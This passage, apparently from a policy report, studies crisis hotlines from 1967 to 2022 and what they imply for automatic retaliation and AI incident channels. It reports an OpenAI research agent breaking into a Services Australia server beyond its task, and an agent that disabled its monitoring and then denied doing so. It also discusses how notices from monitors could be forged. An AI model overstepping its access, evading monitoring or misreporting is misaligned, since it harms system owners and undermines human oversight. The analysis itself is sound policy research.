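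Even so, the hotline was faster than much of the diplomacy around it. On 6 June Johnson proposed a cease-fire with a withdrawal of forces, and Kosygin took eight hours to answer. Meanwhile, the Soviet ambassador at the UN had accepted a simple cease-fire, which left Israeli troops where they were. Thompson said the Americans would probably have accepted the version with a withdrawal. The Soviet Union may therefore have missed a better deal because communication between Moscow and its mission in New York was slow.

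Simon and Simon conclude that a hotline is a poor channel for negotiation and that its speed can deprive leaders of information from slower sources. On 10 June, for example, a KGB officer arranged lunch with an American official to find out how the United States would react if Soviet forces intervened. By the time they met, the leaders had already settled the matter.

### October 1973

In the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, the superpowers again used the hotline to argue about a cease-fire. *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973) reached Washington over the link at 12:36 p.m. on 23 October. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, describes it as a protest against Israeli violations. President Richard Nixon replied 34 minutes later that, as he understood it, the Egyptians had broken the cease-fire. He promised to insist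 that Israel respect it and asked Brezhnev to speak to the Egyptians. The hotline let the two leaders exchange messages quickly, but they still disagreed about who was to blame.

The most dangerous message of the crisis seems not to have gone over the hotline. *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973) arrived at 10 p.m. the next day, and the Americans filed it with their correspondence through Dobrynin. It proposed that the two countries jointly enforce the cease-fire and warned that the Soviet Union might otherwise act alone.

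Nixon was indisposed, and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and other officials decided without him to raise the alert level of American nuclear forces. Mosaic's *Newly Translated Documents Reveal the Extent of the Soviet Union's Escalation* (2018) reports that they were also reacting to intelligence about a Soviet ship bound for Egypt that was believed to be carrying nuclear weapons. In *Stumbling Toward Armageddon*, Radchenko (2018) attributes the confrontation to bad crisis management, not to a Soviet plan to weaken American influence.

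Nixon used the hotline on 27 October, after the worst of the crisis was over. In *Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*, he told Brezhnev that Washington had taken his "serious words" seriously.

This case shows that a message sent over any link between leaders may reach the right building when the person it is meant for cannot deal with it. A committed policy that only the head of government could halt would have the same weakness.

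### Calls to Beijing

The United States and China set up a telephone link between their presidents in 1998 and one between their defence officials in 2008. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reviews what happened when American officials tried to reach their Chinese counterparts in a crisis.

| Year | Incident | What the Americans tried | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by accident | President Clinton called President Jiang Zemin | Jiang refused the call for several days |
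| 2001 | An American intelligence aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided | The US ambassador called the foreign ministry | The ministry answered after 12 hours |
| 2016 | A Chinese vessel seized an American underwater drone | Radio messages asked for its return | The vessel acknowledged the messages, then ignored them |
| 2020 | China feared an American attack before the US election | General Mark Milley used the defence telephone link | He reassured his Chinese counterpart |
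| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan | The defence secretary and Milley tried to reach their counterparts | They could not reach them |
| 2023 | The United States shot down a Chinese balloon | The defence secretary used the defence telephone link | China's defence minister refused the call |

The record is discouraging, but it is an imperfect test of hotlines. In 2001 the ambassador called through ordinary diplomatic channels, and in 2016 nobody seems to have tried the defence link. Freeman and McFarland identify only the 2020 and 2023 calls as using that link, and one of the two succeeded.

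The Belgrade bombing is the case closest to the running example, because the side that caused the damage wanted to explain that it was a mistake. If a committed policy had included a one-day holding period to allow for that explanation, the period would have ended before Jiang took the call.

In 2020, by contrast, China thought an attack might be coming and wanted to know what the United States intended. Milley reportedly promised to call before any attack. Such a promise is weak evidence of intent on its own, since a government planning a surprise attack would make it too. It was probably more convincing because retired officers and other unofficial contacts had already told the Pentagon that the fear was real, so Milley was answering a specific worry. The Chinese side could also watch for signs of preparation, and each day without them made the promise more credible.

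Freeman and McFarland give several reasons for the refusals. Chinese strategists often treat a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage, which a quick conversation might waste. Some Chinese scholars also argue that the two countries are too unequal in military power for the Soviet example to apply; the weaker side may prefer secrecy to reassurance.

A government's organisation can also slow its response to a hotline call. An American officer may have the authority to answer, but a Chinese officer who spoke to a foreign government without approval could face accusations of foreign influence. China's leadership therefore has to agree on a response before anyone picks up, which may take days.

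A defender with a committed policy would have another reason not to answer its hotline, because visibly ignoring it would make the defender's threat more believable. In the game of chicken, a driver who has thrown away the steering wheel might also turn off the radio, so that the other driver has no hope of persuading him. But ignoring the hotline would also make the defender's mistakes harder to correct.

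Ruhl has suggested a text link that would let an official confirm receipt without replying formally. Freeman and McFarland think this might suit the Chinese system better, because a junior official could offer some reassurance without committing the government. The sender would also know that the message had arrived, but not whether anyone with the power to act had read it.

### Whether hotlines encourage risk

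According to Freeman and McFarland, Chinese leaders also object that a hotline is like a seat belt for a speeding driver, who feels safer and goes faster. On this view, a reliable line would encourage American forces to operate closer to China and make those operations look legitimate.

The objection has some force in principle. Suppose a hotline halves the chance that an encounter at sea turns into a fight. If American forces then caused twice as many encounters, the overall danger would be unchanged. If they caused only 50% more, the danger would still fall by a quarter.

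There is little sign that hotlines have had so large an effect on American behaviour. American forces have kept operating near China through more than two decades in which Beijing often did not answer, so they can hardly be relying on an answer. American officials watching Pelosi's visit to Taiwan compared it to two trains on a collision course, with each side convinced that it was within its rights. Both sides went ahead without any assurance that a call would get through. Freeman and McFarland therefore still favour modest efforts to slow escalation, including quiet regular meetings and unofficial channels that Beijing is less likely to suspend.

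This reply addresses the risk of war but not China's main complaint. China objects to the operations themselves, even when nothing goes wrong, so it may see refusing to make them safer as one of the few ways to discourage them.

A committed policy that excuses accidents can make a challenger careless, especially if a hotline call alone can cancel the punishment. If the call only starts an investigation, a careless challenger still faces a serious risk of punishment.

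### The missile that India fired by mistake

On the evening of 9 March 2022, the Indian Air Force accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. Both countries have nuclear weapons. The missile carried no live warhead and was almost certainly a BrahMos, which flies at nearly three times the speed of sound.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* reconstructs the flight. Pakistan's air force detected the missile at 18:43:43, while it was still over India. It crossed the border at 18:46:45 and crashed near the town of Mian Channu at 18:50:29, damaging property but injuring nobody. The missile seems to have had no self-destruct mechanism, so India could not have stopped it after launch.

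India could have warned Pakistan through a hotline between the two armies, but it did not. Air force officials instead hurried to shut down the missile systems to prevent another launch, according to Bloomberg News' *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022). The hotline may have gone unused partly because it belonged to the army, while the missile belonged to the air force. The Centre for Aerospace & Security Studies, a Pakistani think tank, argues that India's silence broke a 1991 agreement under which each country must promptly tell the other about accidental airspace violations.

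Pakistan suspended flights for nearly six hours and reportedly put frontline bases on alert until 14 March. It made the incident public on 10 March, after hearing nothing from India. India's Defence Ministry first acknowledged the missile launch on 11 March, calling it "deeply regrettable" and blaming a technical malfunction, as DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022) reported.

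In August an Indian inquiry found that three officers had departed from standard procedure, and the air force dismissed them, according to Kadidal (2022). India was right that the launch was an accident, but its earlier explanation of the cause was wrong or less than frank. A judge who required an accurate explanation within two days might have rejected a genuine claim of accident.

India's silence also shows that innocent governments do not always call immediately, so a missing call is not a reliable sign of guilt. India said nothing for two days, perhaps because it was embarrassed or did not yet know what had happened.

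Bloomberg News reported, citing unnamed sources, that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because its first assessment suggested that something was wrong. A single missile without a live warhead had landed far from any important target, which made little sense as an attack. At its briefing on 10 March, Pakistan's military said the missile was certainly unarmed and left India to explain it.

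The timing also helped. The Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement* (2024) notes that a cease-fire renewed in 2021 was holding, and that Pakistan was preoccupied with its Afghan border and India with its Chinese one. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the accident would have been far more dangerous during the clashes of 2019. An Indian government lawyer nevertheless told a court that the launch could have led to war, according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*.

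### What an automatic policy would have done

A hotline would have been almost useless if Pakistan had relied on a committed AI policy of firing a missile back whenever one crossed the border. The system could have retaliated before the Indian missile landed. To prevent this, an Indian officer would have had to notice the mistake, get permission to call and reach someone in Pakistan who could halt the system, all within about seven minutes after Pakistan first detected the missile.

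A one-day holding period would have given India time to call, but India took two days to say anything. The system would have gone ahead unless Pakistan's own staff had been allowed to show there had been an error.

A rule that required casualties, a live warhead or several missiles would not have triggered a response. Such a rule comes closest to what protected India in practice, since Pakistan's officers looked at what had landed and concluded that it did not resemble an attack. Like Petrov, they compared the event with their idea of how an attack would begin. The defender could write some of that reasoning into the rule, but an attacker who knew the rule might test it by firing a single unarmed missile.

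The 2022 example may understate how useful a hotline can be, because India had no deadline and may have expected Pakistan to wait. If India had known that a machine would retaliate after 24 hours, it would have had a strong reason to call at once. A defender that wants to hear about accidents should therefore tell the challenger in advance how long it has before retaliation, whom to call and what evidence to bring. Practice calls outside a crisis would help show whether each side could meet the deadline.

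A call could also extend the holding period while someone checks, but attackers would ask for the extension too. With the earlier 2 percent daily risk of losing the ability to punish, two extra days would lower the deterrence limit from 85 to about 82, still enough to deter an attack worth 80. A second two-day extension would lower it to about 78, too low to deter that attack.

### Reading the record

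Hotlines look more effective than they are if governments mostly use them when they already want to avoid war. To see how large this effect could be, suppose there are 100 crises. In 50 of them, both sides want to avoid war, and 5 percent of those end in war. In the other 50, at least one side is willing to fight, and 50 percent end in war. Leaders use a hotline in 80 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second.

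Even if the calls made no difference, only 10 percent of the crises with a call would end in war, compared with about 42 percent of those without one. The real figures are unknown, but governments surely make more use of hotlines in crises that are already less likely to end in war. In 1967 neither superpower wanted to fight the other over Syria. China took a call in 2020, when it feared an attack, and refused one in 2023, when it saw nothing to gain from talking. India and Pakistan avoided a conflict in 2022 without using their hotline.

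Ruhl adds that most crisis messages are secret and that nobody can rerun history without the hotline. Caspar Weinberger, the US defence secretary, called the Moscow link "invaluable in major crises" in 1983, but his opinion is hard to test for the same reasons.

Events within a single crisis are better evidence of a hotline's effect than the outcomes of crises. The Soviet government ignored Johnson's complaint about its press when it came through diplomats, then investigated when it came over the hotline. The leaders, the war and the accusation were the same, so the hotline probably made the difference, although Johnson's blunter wording may have helped. The *Liberty* message also gave Kosygin new facts before he had to decide how to react.

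In both cases a person received the message and was still free to act on it. No message in these episodes stopped a reprisal that was already under way, let alone one carried out by a machine. The record therefore supports using a hotline to prevent a false trigger, for example by explaining an unusual flight before the other side's system reacts to it, but offers much less support for relying on one after the trigger has fired.

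## Crisis channels for incidents caused by AI systems

A hotline helps after an accident only if the caller knows it happened. India's air force soon knew that it had lost a missile, but the owner of an AI system may take weeks to discover that the system has broken into someone else's network. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The channel could help a defender tell an accident from an attack, if the warning arrives before a committed policy triggers a response.

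### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The agreement came at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. The Chinese version is the seventh point in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The two countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, meet for it in November and establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", though neither government defined an incident. The White House used nearly the same words, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, but wrote "super intelligence" instead of AI because President Trump prefers that name.

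US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had focused on the channel in talks the weekend before the summit, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). At that point, the US was proposing notices about AI incidents that could threaten national security (ABC News, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system*, 2026). In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and that each country would be able to alert the other directly to serious incidents. He also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents were serious enough to report or what should happen after an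 alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety, but mentions neither the channel nor the session of the dialogue due that month. The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan, which would cover the relationship as a whole. Trump opposed global AI regulation at the same gathering, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

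| Element | Public position after Shenzhen |
|---|---|
| Incident channel | Agreed in September, with no announcement that it is working |
| Dialogue | Agreed in September, with a session due in November |
| Which incidents count | Unknown |
| Who answers, and how quickly | Unknown |
| What follows an alert | Unknown |
| Military memorandum on crisis communication | Promised "as soon as possible" |
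| Power to halt the other side's system | Not part of any published text |

The military memorandum is a separate promise between the two armed forces. A drone that strayed because of faulty software might fall under either arrangement, and an officer in a hurry would need to know which line to use. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who sees the interest in working-level contacts as an effort to prolong the current stability. That seems a fair reading. So far, though, the two governments have agreed on a purpose but on almost none of the details a duty officer would need.

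### A person in every major decision

Bessent reported a different result from Shenzhen, an agreement that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's account includes only Xi's more general remark that AI should always remain under human control.

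If both governments kept such a promise, neither could run a fully automatic policy of military retaliation. That would remove the danger of a machine striking back by mistake, but also the commitment. Someone would have to approve each reprisal after the attack, so the threat could become a bluff again.

How much the promise rules out depends on what "involved" and "major" mean. The Soviet General Staff would have had to switch Perimeter on in a crisis, so in one sense people were involved in that system too. A cyber reprisal that shut down a port's computers might not count as a major military operation. The other side would also find it very hard to check whether an officer weighs each decision or just confirms what the software recommends. Committed policies could therefore survive the agreement most easily in cyberspace, which is also where AI agents have been causing incidents.

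### The breach of the Medicare portal

One such incident began at about 4 a.m. Canberra time on 19 June 2026. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI later found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, deleted anything or kept its access.

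The warning took almost three months to arrive.

| Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team has a record of the incident | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| Services Australia reads the email | 84 |
| Services Australia confirms the weakness | 88 |
| The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |

Services Australia has a round-the-clock security centre, but OpenAI emailed an address for public tips. Staff found the email in a daily sweep almost 36 hours later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure, according to Hollingworth (2026) in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*.

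Australia had no automatic retaliation policy, but suppose it had set up a system to disable the computers of any foreign intruder in its health networks. The system would probably have done nothing in June, because Services Australia seems to have learned of the breach from OpenAI's email. Its first good evidence would have been OpenAI's own report. If the trigger was a confirmed intrusion, the policy would have fired in September because the agent's owner had been honest.

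A policy like that discourages the notices it depends on. Using the numbers from the running example, suppose the owner loses 100 if the policy fires, and the defender has a 20 percent chance of discovering the intrusion without help. The owner then loses 20 on average by staying silent and 100 by reporting. The defender can correct this by promising not to punish anyone who reports an intrusion, with evidence, before the defender has found it. But some attackers would then take what they wanted and report it as an accident, so the evidence still has to meet the standard of the escape clause.

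Better sensors would have triggered the policy on the morning of the breach. An analyst would have seen an unknown party run commands on a government server, look through its files and test whether it could write to the disk, perhaps soon after a failed attempt on another health agency. A patient spy would behave much the same. When a single unarmed Indian missile landed in an unimportant part of Pakistan, the officers there could see that it made no sense as an attack. The Medicare breach had nothing so odd about it. The best clue that it was innocent was the agent's assignment, which only OpenAI could see.

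### Which warning could have arrived in time

The longer the policy waits for an explanation, the less it deters. With the earlier 2 percent daily risk of losing the ability to punish, and a 10 percent chance that a guilty party can forge its evidence, the defender can wait three days before an attack worth 80 becomes worthwhile and about 51 days before one worth 30 does. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident, so even an immediate report could have missed both deadlines. Services Australia then needed five days to confirm what OpenAI had told it, which alone exceeds the three-day deadline. The ability to carry out a cyber reprisal may last longer than the 2 percent risk implies, unless the other side happens to repair the weakness the defender meant to use. If the daily risk were only 0.5 percent, the policy would still deter attacks worth up to about 56 after 83 days.

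Someone would have had to notice the agent in June to stop a policy with a ten-day holding period. OpenAI was best placed to notice it. A monitor that flagged commands to outside servers might have caught the agent the same morning, and OpenAI could then have called an official authorized to pause the reprisal.

OpenAI could also have told governments beforehand which network addresses its test agents would use. Services Australia could then have checked the intruder's address against that list in minutes. The list would resemble the advance notices of missile launches that Washington and Moscow exchange, except that OpenAI would announce where an accident might come from, not what it would look like. A real attacker might route its intrusion through the company's computers, so a match should start an inquiry rather than excuse the intruder.

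A question from the victim might be even more useful. OpenAI found the incident by searching through billions of agent runs. If Services Australia had detected the intrusion and asked OpenAI about activity on one server during one hour, the search would have been far smaller. A committed policy could automatically send a question like this at the start of its holding period to every government or company that might own the intruder. But a real attacker would then learn that the defender had detected it, and could work out roughly how.

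A warning between the United States and China would have to go through more steps. The company would have to tell its own government, which would have to tell the other government, which would have to reach whoever controlled the policy. Officials in the first government might decide that the incident was too small to mention. An agent that read some statistics and left a test file has hardly threatened national security, but the government that owns the server might take the intrusion for the start of a campaign. If the purpose is to prevent mistaken retaliation, the threshold for a notice should depend on what the other side's sensors are likely to show, because even a harmless intrusion can set off a trigger.

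Once a channel exists, silence also becomes evidence of an attack. Suppose that an accident and an attack seem equally likely, and that attackers send no notice. Silence then lowers the chance of an accident from 50 percent to 9 percent if innocent owners send notice in time in nine cases out of ten, but only to 47 percent if they do so in one case out of ten. The Medicare case suggests that the lower rate is closer to the truth for now. A defender that assumed the higher rate would treat an owner who hadn't noticed the accident as an attacker, so a new channel could do harm until both sides have seen how often it works.

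### Who should call, and about what

Ruhl argued for an AI hotline two years before the agreement and wanted it to cover both military and civilian systems. In one example, an American drone loses contact with the rest of its swarm in the South China Sea, and US officers want Chinese forces to know that whatever the drone does next is unintended. In the other, a civilian laboratory in a third country has trained an advanced system that starts to gather money on stock markets and probe critical infrastructure. China finds out and calls Washington, and the two governments may have only minutes to act.

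These calls would deserve different amounts of trust. The American officers want to avoid punishment, so the Chinese side has reason to doubt them. In the second example, China is a witness. It gains little by inventing the story, unless it wants to get the third country into trouble, and the United States can look for the same signs in its own markets. A defender with a committed policy could reasonably trust a witness more than the suspect, which is one reason for a crisis channel to connect more than two countries.

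Ruhl also proposes that the two countries sign an agreement on AI incidents, like the US-Soviet accidents agreement of 1971, and give notice of major training runs and new military AI systems. They could set up a new hotline or agree to discuss AI on existing ones. Others had suggested copying the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. They include the US National Security Commission on AI and Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, who suggested it in general terms.

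In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Godek and Elmgren base their plan on regular meetings. They model it on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when they are held on a schedule, cover a narrow subject and benefit both sides. The officials would first agree on what counts as an AI incident. They would also share information routinely, settle how to notify each other and review incidents together. Technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry would take part, in both military and non-military groups, while existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world.

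The seats for industry look especially important after the Medicare breach, when all the useful information was in a company's records. Shared definitions would also help anyone writing a committed policy, because an escape clause could refer to a list of incident types that both governments had accepted in peacetime. The two sides would then have less to argue about during a holding period.

None of the four tasks in this plan is to decide who was responsible for an incident, although a joint review might do so. Omitting the question makes diplomatic sense, because neither government will admit to an attack, and talks that turned into accusations would soon stop. But a rival deciding whether to retaliate needs to know who was responsible. If the channel deals only with accidents, every message over it amounts to a claim of innocence, which the recipient has to judge using evidence from elsewhere.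 A government that already believes it is under attack may also conclude that the channel isn't meant for its case, and not call.

One way around this would be to let either side report an event without classifying it. The first notice could include only facts the recipient can check, such as the time, the systems affected and the steps the sender has taken to stop its own system. Both sides could leave intent to the review. Under a committed policy, this notice could be grounds for a short extension, and neither side would have to concede anything.

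The channel needs more than definitions to work. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche has argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries also lack a common idea of how to respond to a notice, so one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise the next step, a promise between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". The Medicare email, which got through but then waited in an inbox, is a small example.

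Both governments still have to decide what they want from the dialogue. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a research centre on international security in Beijing, criticises China for not setting clear aims and for leaving much of the agenda to the Americans. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, has suggested that the two sides might begin by exchanging a little non-sensitive technical information. The title of a piece for the Institute for Security and Technology by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, recommends something similar. Practice at talking seems the most useful of these suggestions, given how often Beijing has declined to answer American calls. Routine notices about trivial incidents would show whether the line works and give each side a record of how honest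 and prompt the other has been.

### Waiting longer or warning faster

A channel that relies on officials may be too slow if there are only minutes to decide, whatever the officials have agreed. The defender can lengthen the delay before its policy acts or send notices faster.

A simpler option is for the defender to wait a fixed time between the trigger and the punishment, whether or not the challenger is guilty. The delay does little harm in a price war, but weapons under attack may not survive it. If the risk of losing them is 1 percent a minute, the defender can wait only about six minutes before an attack worth 80 to the challenger becomes worthwhile, and about an hour and three-quarters before one worth 30 does. A message that took 17 minutes to arrive, as Kosygin's to Johnson did in June 1967, would meet the longer deadline but not the shorter one.

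A fixed delay before punishment and a rule that a person must approve it both give people time to notice a mistake, but only the approval rule lets a reluctant defender back out by doing nothing.

The alternative is to let the two sides' computers exchange notices in a standard machine-readable format. Neither government has announced such a system, but the whole exchange could take only seconds. When a monitor in the challenger's country finds that an AI system has gone outside its instructions, the monitor sends a short message with the time, the addresses involved and the action taken to stop the system. A digital signature shows who sent it. The defender's system checks the signature, compares the details with its own records and, if they match, extends its holding period.

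Small errors would matter more in notices read by programs than in those between diplomats. Albanese dated the Medicare breach to 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), while the Australian timeline puts it early on 19 June. The dates are consistent because it was still 18 June in the United States. A person would quickly realize this, but a program that compared the dates without their time zones might reject a truthful notice.

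A faster channel would not have helped Australia either, because a notice cannot go out until a monitor prompts it. In June, no monitor at OpenAI seems to have raised an alarm that anyone acted on.

The worse problem is that an attacker with its own signing key can send a properly signed notice of an accident that never happened, so the notice alone must not cancel the punishment, as with a hotline call. If the notice only extends the holding period, the attacker gains a delay, which the defender can limit by capping the total extension and ignoring repeated notices about the same event.

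Notices could also be forged. A third country that had stolen China's key could attack the United States and then send a notice in China's name apologizing for an accident. The United States might stand down, or it might wrongly blame China. The thief could also resend an old notice during a new attack, unless each notice carries a serial number and an expiry time. Even the defender's own staff might be tempted to forge an apology from the other side, because it would give them an excuse not to punish.

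A fixed delay weakens deterrence by a predictable amount against every challenger, whereas forgery does no damage until a challenger obtains a stolen key. If notices can cancel the punishment, the threat then no longer deters that challenger, and the defender may not know. Machine-readable notices are therefore a poor substitute for waiting, but a good way to trigger a longer wait. A policy that would normally fire after one minute could hold for six if a valid notice arrived, while officers on both sides tried to confirm it by telephone. Either side could withdraw a compromised key without changing the policy.

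A notice should also come from a monitor that the AI system cannot alter, because an agent that could write its own notices could excuse its own attacks. One of OpenAI's agents disabled some of its monitoring and then denied it. If a notice can delay a reprisal automatically, whoever controls the signing key has some influence over when a rival's weapons fire. Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly offered the other such influence, and a government that did would want more than one person to control the key.

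## Overrides that need several parties to agree

A joint override divides the power to stop a committed policy among several holders, so that no one person can misuse or sell it. The holders may all work for the defender, like five officials in different ministries. The defender and the challenger may instead hold one key each, with both keys needed to stop the policy. Or the defender may give the power to outsiders, such as other governments or a court. How well an override works depends partly on how many holders must agree, but much more on what each would gain from stopping the policy.

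### How a threshold key works

A threshold key is a stop code split into several pieces so that a set number of them, say any three of five, can rebuild it. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir described a way to make one. Suppose the code is 7. The designer picks a curve that passes through 7 at x = 0, such as y = 7 + 2x + x², and gives each of the five holders one point on it. At x = 1 to 5, the y values are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Three points are enough to fix a curve of this type, so any three holders can work out its value at x = 0, which is the code. Two holders learn nothing about the code, because curves through their two points can have any value at x = 0. Real systems use far larger numbers and choose the curve at random.

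*Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (Frankel, 1990) proposes split codes of this kind for destroying a missile after a mistaken launch. Different stations could each transmit one piece for the missile to combine, so a thief would have to steal pieces from several places. A simpler method is to give each holder a separate key and have the system count valid signatures, which also leaves a record of who agreed.

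Suppose each of five holders approves 90 percent of rightful requests to halt and 10 percent of wrongful ones, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least three approve a rightful request is

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.991

Swapping the 0.9 and the 0.1 gives 0.009, the chance for a wrongful request. The table also shows the deterrence limit, using the same trigger as before.

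| Who must agree | Rightful requests approved | Wrongful requests approved | Deterrence limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single holder | 90% | 10% | 85 |
| Any one of five | 99.999% | 41% | 56 |
| Any two of five | 99.95% | 8% | 87 |
| Any three of five | 99.1% | 0.9% | 94 |
| Any four of five | 92% | 0.05% | 95 |
| All five | 59% | 0.001% | 93 |

Requiring any three of five holders to agree to an override is much better than relying on a single holder, both for deterrence and for protecting innocent challengers, because several people have to make the same mistake at once. Requiring more than three adds almost nothing to deterrence and punishes more innocent challengers. If all five must agree, the system punishes an innocent challenger after 41 percent of false triggers.

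Holders also have to answer in time. If each can respond before the deadline only 80 percent of the time, the share of rightful requests that pass falls to 86 percent when any three of the five holders must approve, and to 19 percent when all five must.

### Holders who share a motive

After a real attack, the holders' mistakes may not be independent. Suppose all five belong to the government that made the threat. Like the defender, each would prefer to avoid the losses that punishing would bring. If they vote on that preference, they approve every request, and the deterrence limit is zero whether the rule requires one signature or five.

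A partial version of this problem is more likely. Suppose that after one trigger in five, a shared fear of escalation leads every holder to approve, and that otherwise they judge independently. If any three of the five holders can approve an override, wrongful approvals rise from 0.9 percent to about 21 percent and the limit drops to 75, too low to deter the attack worth 80. If all five must sign, the limit is 74.

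Shared evidence has a similar effect. If all the holders rely on one log that a guilty challenger can forge 10 percent of the time, a successful forgery will fool all of them. Five copies of the same AI model would be poor holders because a message that misled one copy would probably mislead the rest.

### When the two rivals hold the key together

One reason to give the challenger one of two keys is that it knows whether it attacked. Another is that neither side then has to trust the other with sole power to stop the system. After a false trigger, both would want to turn their keys, because punishment would leave them worse off by a combined 140.

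Unfortunately, punishment together costs them the same 140 after a real attack. Both gain by cancelling it, and they only have to agree on how to share the gain. If they split it equally, the challenger pays the defender 30, and each ends up 70 better off than under punishment. The table leaves out the gain and damage from the attack itself, since neither side can change those any more.

| After a real attack | Challenger | Defender |
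|---|---|---|
| Punishment goes ahead | −100 | −40 |
| Both sides cancel and the challenger pays 30 | −30 | +30 |
| Gain from cancelling | 70 | 70 |

The challenger can foresee this bargain. It expects to lose 30 instead of 100 if it attacks, so it goes ahead with any attack worth more than 30. Trigger errors lower this threshold slightly. The challenger would lose 30 after 95 percent of attacks, but also 5 percent of the time when it held back, so the deterrence limit is 30 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 27. The challenger would therefore go ahead with the original attack, which is worth 30.

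An equal split is an assumption. The economists Miller and Watson, who model the bargaining explicitly, find that what two parties can achieve in a lasting relationship depends critically on their relative bargaining power. The defender would have to capture 120 of the 140 to make the challenger pay at least 80, and a defender visibly desperate to avoid a war will not manage that.

The defender can also charge an innocent challenger, which would still pay 30 after a false trigger to avoid a punishment that would cost it 100. A false trigger that used to cost the defender 40 now earns it 30, so the defender has a reason to neglect its sensors or even to stage a false trigger. And if the challenger expects to pay whether or not it attacks, the threat doesn't deter it from attacking.

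### Punishments that both sides would rather drop

Economists met this problem in the theory of repeated games, where the same players face each other repeatedly. The usual test of a threat is subgame perfection, which requires that no player would want to back out alone when the time came to punish. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that this test is too weak if the players can talk, because they may agree to back out together.

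Suppose two firms earn 3 each while both keep their prices high and 1 each in a price war. A firm that undercuts the other earns 4 and leaves its rival with nothing. The firms might try to keep prices high by threatening an endless price war after any undercutting. Neither could escape that war alone, because a firm that raised its price would drop from 1 to 0. But both would earn more if they forgave the undercutting and went back to high prices, and if they expect to do that, the threat will not deter either of them.

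Farrell and Maskin call an agreement weakly renegotiation-proof if it never leads the players into a situation that both would gladly exchange for another situation the same agreement allows. They prove that patient players can sustain an outcome in this way if, for each possible cheater, there is a punishment that meets two conditions:

- the cheater does worse than under the agreement, even if it responds as well as it can
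- the other player does at least as well as under the agreement

The two firms have such a punishment, in which the cheater keeps its price high for a while and the other firm undercuts it. The punisher earns 4 instead of 3, so it has no reason to forgive early. The cheater accepts this because resisting would earn it only 1 and restart the punishment. Bernheim and Ray (1989) independently arrived at the same definition in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*.

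In Farrell and Maskin's theory, past behaviour can decide which of several outcomes the players choose, as long as no alternative is better for both. They reject the argument that players should ignore every offence because it is in the past, since that would rule out all threats.

The threat in the running example fails the second condition because the defender loses 40 by punishing. A system that nobody can stop avoids this problem because it leaves the rivals nothing to renegotiate. The problem returns if the two rivals share a key that can stop the system.

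The theory also suggests punishing violators with fines. *Renegotiation Proof Relational Contracts* (2013) points out that members of a cartel will be tempted to overlook a violation if the penalty is a price war, but not if the violator pays them a fine. The parties still need another punishment in case the violator refuses to pay, and they may want to renegotiate that one too. Under a committed policy, a defender that profits from punishing will not forgive a real attack, but it will not want to forgive a false trigger either, so someone else has to decide whether the attack was real.

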